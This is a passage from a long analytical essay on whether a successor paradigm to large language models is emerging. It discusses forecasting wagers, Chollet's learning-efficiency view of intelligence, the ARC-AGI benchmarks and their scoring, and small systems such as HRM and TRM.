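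An advance as big as the transformer might also not be the one that AGI requires. If there were an even chance that it was, the 25% would fall to 12.5%. But Alexander thinks the law underestimates the chance of such an advance, because the number of AI researchers is growing at an unprecedented pace and AI will soon be able to help them. The commenter who priced a human lifetime of compute thought that cheap compute alone could not justify more than about a 25% chance of a much better paradigm within ten years, while the formula gives 53% for an advance the size of the transformer over the same period. Alexander's numbers are a good reply to anyone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades away, but they are too rough to use as a forecast.

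### Signs that would also appear without a shift

If the successor comes gradually, it should first appear as a hybrid, an LLM with one part that uses the new method. The hybrid should perform slightly better than similar LLMs, and the gap should widen over several releases as developers improve the new part. Large laboratories would probably adopt it early, since they own the clusters that an inefficient method needs and the models to combine it with. Byrnes expects almost the opposite, that the successor will come from a small group with few chips and no product.

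These signs could therefore help to decide between Greenblatt and Byrnes after a shift. They are much worse at showing that one is under way, because LLM developers change their designs all the time. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes several changes to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each piece of text to the others. Sparse attention, which skips some of the comparisons, spread through the GPT models, and Meta's LLaMA models moved from standard attention to a version in which groups of attention heads share some of the work. Both families were still LLMs after these changes. Ordinary progress regularly produces hybrids with modest gains at large laboratories, so seeing one would be about as likely without a shift as with one, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

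Absorption could hide even a complete change of algorithm. Suppose a company adds to its LLM a component that keeps learning after release. The component accounts for a tenth of the system's ability on long projects in the first version and nine-tenths by the fourth. The company sells all four versions under one name, and reviewers compare each with the one before. No single release marks the shift, and most customers would still call the product an LLM.

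An ablation could reveal the change, since removing the component from the fourth version would destroy most of that ability. But outsiders cannot run one on a model whose workings the company keeps secret. When Byrnes asked for a list of the improvements behind recent LLMs, Greenblatt told him much of that information was proprietary. Outsiders would have to rely on what the company disclosed about compute and data, or on tests of how the product learns.

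Gradual progress in the laboratory could also look sudden to customers. In a discussion of Alexander's essay, one reader imagined an AI that learns on the job but needs 100 times as many demonstrations as a person, or 500 to 1,000 for a task that a person picks up in 5 to 10. No employer would accept that, so a company might improve the method a great deal before it had anything to sell. Greenblatt could then be right that the algorithm improves gradually, while outsiders still got the short warning that Byrnes predicts.

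### The Frankle and Rush wager

A bet between the machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush shows how much a dated signpost depends on its wording. The proposition, which Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces, is that a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks when the bet resolves on 1 January 2027. The bet has several of the features a signpost needs, including a date, a field and a rough threshold, but the phrase "Transformer-like" is a problem.

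In standard attention, a model compares each piece of text with all the earlier pieces, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. Mamba, a rival design, also keeps a running summary. Hybrid models combine one of these designs with standard attention. Jamba mixes Mamba layers with standard attention layers, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use linear attention in about three-quarters of their layers and standard attention in the rest.

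Traders on Manifold asked whether a hybrid like Jamba would count, and on the similar question for 2026 someone asked whether Mamba was itself a transformer. Other questions on the site differ in their definitions. Under the rules of *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a network qualifies if attention layers, including linear attention, combine most of the information across the text. The rules of *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* require multi-head self-attention, the original mechanism, at the model's core, with a list of permitted changes. A model like Kimi Linear easily meets the first definition, but might pass or fail the second depending on how the judge reads "core" and the list.

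The proposition would be very hard to disprove if "Transformer-like" were read leniently. One online commenter thought it extremely unlikely to fail, even if a better architecture appeared, because designs such as Mamba can be rewritten as special cases of linear attention. By that reasoning, almost any successor that processes text in sequence would count as Transformer-like.

Forecasters seem to be reading the question differently. The Manifold market on the wager stood at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 19 forecasters gave 98% in October 2025 to a nearly identical question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). The Metaculus title omits the "-like" after "transformer", which if anything should make a positive result harder to get. The gap is probably due more to doubts about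 the judging, and to the small number of participants, than to different knowledge of the technology. The wager remains open until New Year's Day, and the proposition has a good chance because hybrid models keep some full attention and a judge could reasonably count them.

Whoever wins the wager, the result will be weak evidence about whether a non-scaling paradigm has arrived. The wager is about architecture, the way a network's parts connect, but a new paradigm in Byrnes's sense requires a new way of learning. A transformer trained with a radically more efficient learning algorithm would be such a shift, yet the proposition would still hold. It would fail if a Mamba model took the lead after ordinary training on text prediction, even though the way of learning had not changed. For a related reason, one Manifold trader sold his bet against transformers, expecting researchers to stop looking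 for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

The result might matter little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer sees a 10% chance that a shift is under way, and thinks transformers have a 10% chance of losing the lead if it is and a 5% chance if it isn't. If transformers keep the lead, her estimate that a shift is under way falls only to 9.5%, and if they lose it, it rises to 18%. A wager on the paradigm itself would have to allow any architecture and specify how much compute or data a system may use to reach a given level of ability.

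## The view that learning efficiency is the thing to measure

The idea of comparing systems by what they need in order to learn predates the LLM boom. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He objected to ranking AI programs by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer with unlimited data can make a program as skilled at a task as she likes without showing how well it would cope with something new.

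The habit of judging intelligence by skill at a task comes from judging people, where it works. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can learn many other things. But a chess program's skill may come from its programmers. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to pick up new skills across a broad range.

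### The terms of the definition

Chollet's definition relates skill to four other things. *Scope* is the range of tasks the claim covers. *Priors* are what the system has before learning, and *experience* is what it then learns from. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the test differs from anything that prepared the system for it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required.

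Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a card game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. By Chollet's measure, the first is far more intelligent, provided both began with the same priors. If its programmer had written a winning strategy into it, learning in 50 games would be little evidence of intelligence. The result would be more impressive if the test used rules that neither program had practised, and even more so if it held for a hundred different games.

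The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Someone watching for a new paradigm can leave that question open, because she only needs the measure to detect the kind of advantage a rival would have. It mostly does, with the large exception of an advantage in compute. Chollet treats efficiency in computation, time and energy separately from efficiency in experience, and Byrnes's factor of a thousand is about compute. An algorithm that needed as much data as an LLM but a thousandth of the compute would be a non-scaling paradigm, yet it would show no advantage on a measure that counted only experience.

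### Why a small system could show the difference

If Chollet is right, an observer can test a new system before it is useful. She can give two learners the same small amount of experience and compare their skill, or compare how much experience each needs to reach the same skill. A better algorithm should learn more efficiently even in a program too small to sell. Byrnes expects the successor to large language models to look like a toy until very late, and learning efficiency gives specialists something definite to measure before then.

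The comparison can make a method look better or worse than it is. A small program may learn from few examples because its builder knew what kind of puzzle was coming and wrote that knowledge in. A good method may also look ordinary at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers helps more as models grow, so a small-scale contest between the two would have understated the most important change of the last decade.

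### Puzzles on a grid

Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, at most 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling each closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and each has too few examples for ordinary statistical learning.

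To make the comparison between people and machines fair, the tasks draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together and persist. Chollet cannot take away the rest of what a solver knows, so he chose tasks on which it should not help. The definition would require him to measure priors and experience, but he tries to make them irrelevant instead.

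The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning. At least two people solved each task within two attempts, according to ARC Prize (2025), but a typical person doesn't solve them all. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives 60% as the average human score, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates 53% or lower for one of the hidden sets.

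ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three test sets of 120 tasks each, eWeek reported. One test set is public. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the second, semi-private set to verify the scores of commercial models. Those models run on their developers' servers, so the tasks could leak. The foundation reserves the third, fully private set for its competition.

The foundation also plots each score against the cost per task, because it considers solving problems cheaply to be part of intelligence (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*). This exposes systems that use enormous amounts of computation to get their answers. But the plotted cost covers only running the test, not what the developer spent on pretraining, except for any part the developer recovers through its prices. A small program trained only on ARC puzzles could therefore appear at the same point on the chart as an LLM trained on trillions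 of words.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player must explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there. Like the puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, which also covers intuitive physics and the recognition that some objects pursue goals. They avoid words, numerals and conventions such as green for "go".

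The designers tried to rule out luck and repetition. Except in the easy opening levels, they wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They also considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together.

The 25 public games are easier than the rest and deliberately different from them. The semi-private and fully private sets have 55 games each. About ten members of the public tried each game for the first time at a test centre in San Francisco, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. This rule is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games, in which 145 of 342 plays (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished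 it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | the same, with several steps of reasoning | work out the rules and goal of a game |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes for a finished game |
| What earns points | correct answers | correct answers | finishing levels in few actions |

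### From actions to a score

In version 3, the foundation counts how many actions a system takes to finish a level and compares this with a human figure. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which took the human figure from the second-best of ten first-time players. The level score was (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1. Because the ratio was squared, a system got almost no credit for finishing by trial and error. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 got 25%, and one that needed 100 got 1%.

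An official run would not score even that 1%. To save money, the foundation planned to stop a system once it had used five times as many actions as a human, so it would stop this one after 50 actions, with a score of zero for the level.

The foundation revised the rule on 14 April 2026. It kept the square but replaced the second-best player with the median of those who finished the level, and raised the maximum from 1 to 1.15. It had found a level where an unlucky early choice made the best result impossible. It had also found that players who beat the human figure on almost every level were scoring below 100% overall because of one poor level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* still gave the revised rule in late November.

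ARC Prize put the effect at about half a percentage point when frontier models scored below 1%, but it could be large for a stronger system. Suppose the second-best player took 10 actions on a level, the median player took 14, and the AI took 20. The April change raises the AI's score from 25% to 49% even though it plays the same way, so results from before and after the change aren't comparable.

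The *ARC-AGI-3* paper and the official scorer also differ slightly in how they calculate level scores. The paper caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 1.32. According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software for playing such games, the official scorer squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. The foundation's documentation matches the scorer. The difference affects only how much a high score on one level can make up for a low score on another.

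Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so a system that fails the last level can get at most 10/15 of the points. The total score is the average over all games. The percentage is easy to misread. A system that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

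### Whether few actions means efficient learning

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. They overlap, but an action count includes moves that anyone would need even after learning the game. For example, if a level's shortest solution is 40 actions, a person might finish in 50, using 10 to find out how it works, and an AI might finish in 60, using 20. The AI would score 69% even though it needed twice as much exploration.

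Thinking isn't counted either. Only moves that affect the game are, so a system may reason for an hour before each one. Most importantly, the count begins when the game does, so it measures *adaptation efficiency*, which is how little new experience an already trained system needs for a new task. *From-scratch sample efficiency* would count all experience since the system's weights were random, including all of pretraining. Chollet's definition is closer to the second, because it includes all of a system's experience. An LLM could match people on version 3 and still have needed vastly more experience than they did.

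Forum user momom2 raised a different complaint, about the choice of human baseline. *momom2's Shortform* compared the headline contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The foundation keeps only games that some people finish and takes its baseline from those who succeed, so people score 100% more or less by definition. This is a fair criticism of the headline, but it matters less for comparing how fast two AI systems learn, because both are scored against the same baseline. The maximum score is a bigger problem for that comparison, since two systems well above the human level would tie. *VISTA* reports total actions alongside the score for this reason.

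### When the test becomes a target

For several years, scaling up LLMs did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1, as Chollet intended. Developers scaled up base LLMs more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score by any method stayed around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. Chollet called this a "step-function increase", after GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% (statement reproduced by Simon Willison, 2024). The jump reflected a real change in method, but the new method was a way of training and running LLMs. A jump on ARC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a new paradigm is overtaking LLMs.

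Once a test matters, developers can also train for it. Hiding the answers prevents memorisation, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a way around that. A developer has a model invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the solutions, then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, little in the hidden set is unfamiliar to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. In Chollet's terms, the models' skill had again come from experience.

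While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number codes for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. ARC material must have been well represented in its training data, but this doesn't show how much that raised its score. Version 2 of ARC was especially vulnerable to such training because its test sets closely resembled one another. The similarity made scores comparable between sets, but it also meant that practice on similar puzzles helped models do better.

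The foundation responds by issuing new versions. It describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Knoop, says the foundation plans one release a year up to version 5. For version 3, the foundation also made the private games unlike the public ones and tried to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. It cannot directly check what a company put into a closed model's training data.

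New versions serve the foundation's purpose of showing what people can still do and AI cannot, but they are less suited to detecting a new paradigm. If designers make each version hard for current AI, the first scores will almost certainly be low, and some rise afterwards is likely under any paradigm. A different kind of system may also start with an advantage over LLMs, because the designers had mainly LLMs in mind. In a preview contest for version 3, for example, a small network that learned which moves were likely to change the screen won with 12.58%, largely by searching.

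An old version of ARC-AGI can still be useful if the tester controls what systems learn from. Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that version 1 remains an open test of data efficiency if it excludes LLMs and systems trained on masses of synthetic puzzles. Every remaining system then learns from about 1,000 puzzles. This comes closer to Chollet's definition than the leaderboard does, because the training experience is known and fixed. The builder's own knowledge of the puzzles could still help, and success would show efficiency only on a narrow range of tasks.

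### How the foundation read the scores of 2026

In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement on version 3 would be real progress towards AGI. The improvement came in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt accepts that Astra passed the human baseline. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. Kamradt, whose draft Chollet reviewed, calls this a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. He notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is far more open-ended, and that the foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

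The result is harder to reconcile with another claim in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. In April the foundation still held that the reasoning of such models, unlike human reasoning, depends on how well their training covered a subject, and that this was a key reason they fall short of AGI. Five months later, a model was learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. Either the limit is weaker than the foundation thought, or OpenAI's training had covered similar games well enough to hide the limit.

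Astra was much more expensive than the human testers. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The testers received about $130 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished. Kamradt estimates that the electricity to power a brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Work on a fourth version had begun before Astra's result. In April, onpagenews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) reported that the foundation was recruiting someone to lead the work. Kamradt gives no design or date in the post, but says the foundation is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, already describes version 4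 as a test of open-ended innovation. An open-ended task has no winning move at which to stop counting, so the foundation would probably need a new way to measure efficiency.

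## Small systems on ARC's static puzzles

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, reported that their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters, had solved 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. They said the brain had inspired its design, and they trained it on about 1,000 puzzles and no text. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) lists a score of 15.8% on the same benchmark for DeepSeek's R1, an LLM with 671 billion parameters. HRM's result looked like the first of the four candidate signs, a small system with a new design that beat much larger models on novel puzzles.

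Other small systems followed, and some scored much higher. Their results show that a network can learn many of these puzzles without LLM-scale training. They are much weaker evidence that a new learning algorithm is coming, because the part of HRM that came from neuroscience turned out to matter little, and the strongest small systems since then have been transformers.

### How HRM solves a puzzle

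HRM contains two small transformers of four layers each. Each one updates its own set of numbers, called a state. One state changes often and the other changes less often, in imitation of brain regions that work at different speeds. In simplified notation, the updates are:

- fast state ← F(fast state + slow state + puzzle grid)
- slow state ← S(fast state + slow state)

The program makes two fast updates and one slow one, then repeats the sequence. After these six updates, it turns the slow state into a predicted grid, which completes one pass of an outer loop. The next pass starts from the final states of the last one, so the program can improve on its earlier answer. At test time it makes 16 passes. A grid therefore goes through the equivalent of 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers, although the program stores only eight.

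During training, the program compares the predicted grid with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the weights. To save memory, it calculates the adjustment from only the last two of the six updates. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem that applies once the states have stopped changing.

The training program also makes up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. HRM solves many variants of each test puzzle, reverses the changes in its answers and chooses among them by how often each answer appears.

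A person solving an ARC puzzle compares the worked examples to find what they have in common. HRM instead receives one grid at a time, with an identifier that labels the puzzle and variant. Training on the examples teaches it which transformation goes with each label, and it later receives the test grid with the same label. HRM therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data. Its developers have to use test-time training, which means adjusting the model's weights on the worked examples of the puzzles it will be tested on.

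### What ARC Prize found when it took HRM apart

Posts about HRM drew more than 4 million views on X, and ARC Prize checked the result. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of 100 puzzles from the semi-private set. On version 2, it solved two or three of 120 puzzles (2%).

HRM's drop from 41% on the public set to 32% on the semi-private set was larger than usual, but the two sets in version 1 differ in difficulty. If HRM had only fitted the public puzzles, ARC Prize would have expected a score of about 10% or less. The verified score was therefore real, and impressive for a network of that size.

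The ablations were stronger evidence against a new paradigm. When ARC Prize replaced the two-speed core with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. Nobody had tuned the transformer for the task, and HRM used more compute, which may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues had compared HRM with a plain network of the same size, which scored 21%, but that network lacked the rest of HRM's training procedure.

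The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one refinement instead of none added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from training with the loop. A network trained with 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points. The loop is useful, but it did not come from a new theory of the brain. ARC Prize notes that it resembles the Universal Transformer, which also feeds a transformer's output back into it and learns when to stop.

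ARC Prize also tested HRM with less training data. HRM had originally learned from the examples in 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles. Trained on only those 400, it still scored 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly memorises solutions to the puzzles on the test, and compared it to CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu that starts from random weights and trains on one puzzle at a time. CompressARC scores 21%, and ARC Prize guessed that HRM would score about the same if it also trained on each puzzle separately.

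If that guess is right, "memorises" is a little too strong. The score would fall from 41% to 31% without the other puzzle collections, and to about 21% without the other evaluation puzzles. About half of the score would then depend on practice with other puzzles, which is some evidence that skills carry over. A later transformer by Vakde similarly dropped from 44% to 20% when it trained on each puzzle alone.

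### A smaller network without the biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, thought HRM's biological justification made it hard to tell which parts were helping. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network. She treats the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as working notes. The network updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It does this three times in each pass, for up to 16 passes.

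TRM, which has 7 million parameters, scored 44.6% on version 1 and 7.8% on version 2. In the same table, HRM scored 40.3% and 5.0%. All four figures are for public puzzles. The TRM paper won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards.

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the design on very hard Sudokus, with 1,000 for training and 423,000 for testing. Her ablations show what happens when TRM becomes more like HRM, or has more or fewer states:

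| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer updates | 79.5% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| HRM itself | 55.0% |

The training shortcut did the most harm. HRM's developers had presented it as closer to how a brain might learn, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the states had not settled when the program applied it. The more conventional method, which calculates the adjustment from a whole sequence of updates, raised the score by 31 points. Others have since simplified the design further, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes one successor that keeps only one state and gives the network earlier information again at each update.

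TRM also got worse when its network got bigger. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks fit the few training examples too closely, though she says she has no theory to support this. A small network is useful when data is scarce, but a rival to LLMs would eventually have to turn extra resources into wider ability, and TRM has not yet been shown to do this.

The Sudoku result is weak evidence about LLMs. The three she lists scored zero, but conventional programs have long solved Sudokus almost instantly. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku solved none of the large mazes she also tested it on, and scored 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1. She had to change the network's structure to suit the problem.

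The figure of 7 million parameters counts only the network that processes the grids. Vakde objects that it leaves out more than 100 million weights in the table of puzzle labels. The table could be even larger, because each variant of each puzzle has its own label made of 512 numbers, so 960 puzzles with 1,000 variants each would need about 490 million.

### The puzzle label and the vote

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) used the 400 public evaluation puzzles to test the copy of TRM that ARC Prize had released for verification, counting only the system's first choice. With 1,000 variants of each puzzle and a vote among the answers, TRM scored 40.00%. The trained network alone, given one unaltered grid and no vote, scored 29.25%, so the variants and voting added almost 11 points.

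They also checked TRM's answer after each step of recursion. It scored 38.25% after the first step, and further steps raised that only to 40.50%. This fits ARC Prize's finding that HRM's loop helps mainly during training. TRM may need the repeated corrections to learn a puzzle, but it doesn't solve the test grid through a long chain of reasoning.

The researchers then gave TRM the correct grids with either blank or random labels, and it solved none of the puzzles. They suggest that the label works like a key that retrieves a stored program, which the small network then runs.

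The score of zero is less bad than it sounds, because TRM receives the rule only through the label, and a wrong label removes that information. A person who saw the test grid but none of the examples would do no better. The experiment shows that TRM keeps the rule in its weights, but TRM still learned it from a few examples.

In practice, TRM needs another training run to solve a new puzzle, while a person can read the examples and start solving it. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had also tried giving their network the examples to read. They said this worked well with larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but labels worked better with the small official collection. The benchmark may therefore have rewarded the less flexible design.

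### Ordinary transformers catch up and pass

Vakde reached TRM's level without recursion by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% on the public version 1 puzzles and 7% on version 2, and the whole version 1 run cost 67 cents. Much of the version 1 score depended on a code for each cell's position in the grid and a label for each puzzle. Without either one, the score dropped to 24%. Vakde concludes that researchers gave recursion too much credit based on too few ablations.

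A much better result came in September 2026 from the IT company Cognizant, which had been trying to use evolutionary search on ARC, with a network to judge the candidate answers. The search disappointed, but a supporting model built to propose answers was good at solving the puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes this model, a transformer with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public version 1 puzzles and about 17% on version 2. Combining eight separately trained copies raised the scores to about 80% and 22%.

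Cognizant's model predicts an output grid one cell at a time, the way an LLM predicts text. Unlike HRM, it receives a worked example along with the test grid. It also trains on the examples from the evaluation puzzles. The model receives each cell's row and column and learns to predict four cells ahead, which raised the score from 70% to 76%. Separate code rejects answers that break a pattern shared by all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output sizes, and ranks the rest.

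Training and testing took a little over four hours on one H100. TRM took about three days on four H100s, or roughly 70 times as many chip-hours, and scored 31 points lower. This very fast progress took less than a year and came from better engineering of a transformer.

The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest also used a known type of model. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters. The model scored 24% on the fully private version 2 set at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The next two teams scored 16.5% and 12.6%. NVARC's model is small only compared with frontier models, and its training did not start from random weights.

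AlexNot is the only system here that uses no neural networks. Case and Danger built it to search for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It evolves candidate programs by repeatedly changing and selecting them, guided by hand-written detectors for patterns such as objects and symmetry. It solved 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles, using 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. When they combined it with NVARC, the two systems together scored 31.53% on the 2026 contest's leaderboard.

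| System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Reported compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, 27M parameters | 41% public, 32% semi-private | 5% public, 2% semi-private | $1.48 a puzzle on version 1, training included |
| TRM, 7M plus its labels | 44.6% public | 7.8% public | about 3 days on four H100s |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% public | 7% | 67 cents in total for version 1, training included |
| NVARC, 4B | | 24% private | $0.20 a puzzle, pretraining excluded |
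| Cognizant's transformer, 75M | about 76% public | about 17% | just over 4 hours on one H100, training included |
| AlexNot, no neural network | | 13.33% public | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| AlexNot with NVARC | | 31.53% on the contest leaderboard | within the contest's limits |

The 31.53% is provisional. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the 2026 standings use the semi-private set while the contest is running, but scores on the private set decide the winners. Using a second set protects against luck, which matters in a contest with so many entries (1,455 teams made 15,154 in 2025), because anyone who tries many versions and keeps the best will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance. It also means the 31.53% and NVARC's 24% from 2025 come from different puzzles, so the difference between them does not measure exactly what AlexNot added.

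The final 2026 scores, due around the end of the year, will be the last from an official contest on version 2. The contest offers a bonus for reaching 85%, but even a score that high would need an audit before it counted as a sign of a new paradigm. Entrants may fine-tune an existing model, as NVARC did, so their scores can rise simply because LLM developers release better small models.

### Which LLMs the small systems beat

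Headlines about HRM and TRM compared them with selected LLMs. The two models scored higher than R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on version 1, but OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5%, at very high cost, six months before HRM appeared. Jolicoeur-Martineau included stronger systems in her own table. xAI's Grok-4 scored 66.7% on version 1 and 16.0% on version 2, and a custom program built around it scored 79.6% and 29.4%.

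| Date | Small system | Strong LLM result at that date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | HRM: 32% on version 1, 2% on version 2 (verified) | o3: 87.5% on version 1 (December 2024), 3% on version 2 |
| October 2025 | TRM: 44.6% and 7.8% | program built around Grok-4: 79.6% and 29.4% |
| Late 2025 | NVARC: 24% on version 2 | the same Grok-4 program: 29.4% on version 2 |
| September 2026 | Cognizant's eight models: about 80% and 22% | above 90% on version 2 |

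These comparisons are rough because many of the small systems' scores are for public puzzles, while ARC Prize tests commercial models on hidden ones. This difference tends to favor the small systems. On version 2, HRM's public score of 5% was slightly higher than o3's score and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.9%, but its verified score of 2% was lower than both.

On version 2, the best score reported here for a small network trained from scratch rose from 7.8% to about 22% between October 2025 and September 2026. Over the same period, the best LLM result rose from about 29% to more than 90%. The gap grew from roughly 22 points to at least 68, so small networks were not catching up.

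Cognizant scored 17% with a single model, close to Grok-4's score a year earlier. A small system can match the previous year's best models while falling further behind the current ones. Readers can't see this from an announcement that lists the models the system beat without their dates.

Like the ARC Prize Foundation, Vakde reasonably suspects that LLMs owe much of their progress on these puzzles to training on synthetic ones, and points out that base models remained below 10% on version 2. If so, the LLMs' lead is real but doesn't show which kind of system learns more from the same puzzles.

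### What each bill leaves out

The costs on ARC Prize's charts exclude an LLM's pretraining, but the costs given for several of the small systems include all their training. HRM cost ARC Prize $148.50 for 100 puzzles, including training. Vakde's 67 cents and Cognizant's four hours also include training.

The small systems use far less total compute. At an H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Cognizant's run used at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4. But GPT-4 could also write letters and computer programs, and Cognizant does not claim that its model could replace a frontier LLM across other tasks.

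Dividing a bill by the number of puzzles can mislead in the other direction. Vakde's 67 cents, spread over 400 puzzles, comes to less than a fifth of a cent each. Someone with a single new puzzle couldn't get an answer at that price, because the transformer would first have to train on it, and the training would work less well without the other puzzles. An LLM needs only one more run to answer one more puzzle. Vakde accepts this criticism and now reports the total.

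AlexNot is the cheapest to run, at $0.000035 a puzzle, so 240 puzzles would cost less than one cent. That price doesn't include the thought that Case and Danger put into its pattern detectors, which count as priors in Chollet's terms.

### Where the skill can come from instead

Some of a small system's skill may come from sources other than its learning algorithm. Test-time training is the most disputed of these. The benchmark is designed to test learning from a puzzle's examples, and the correct answers to the test grids stay hidden, so some critics of Vakde's work were wrong to call it "training on test". Critics can fairly object that these systems study all the evaluation puzzles together, often for hours, while a person meets them one at a time. This helps the systems a great deal, as the fall to 20% in Vakde's experiment shows.

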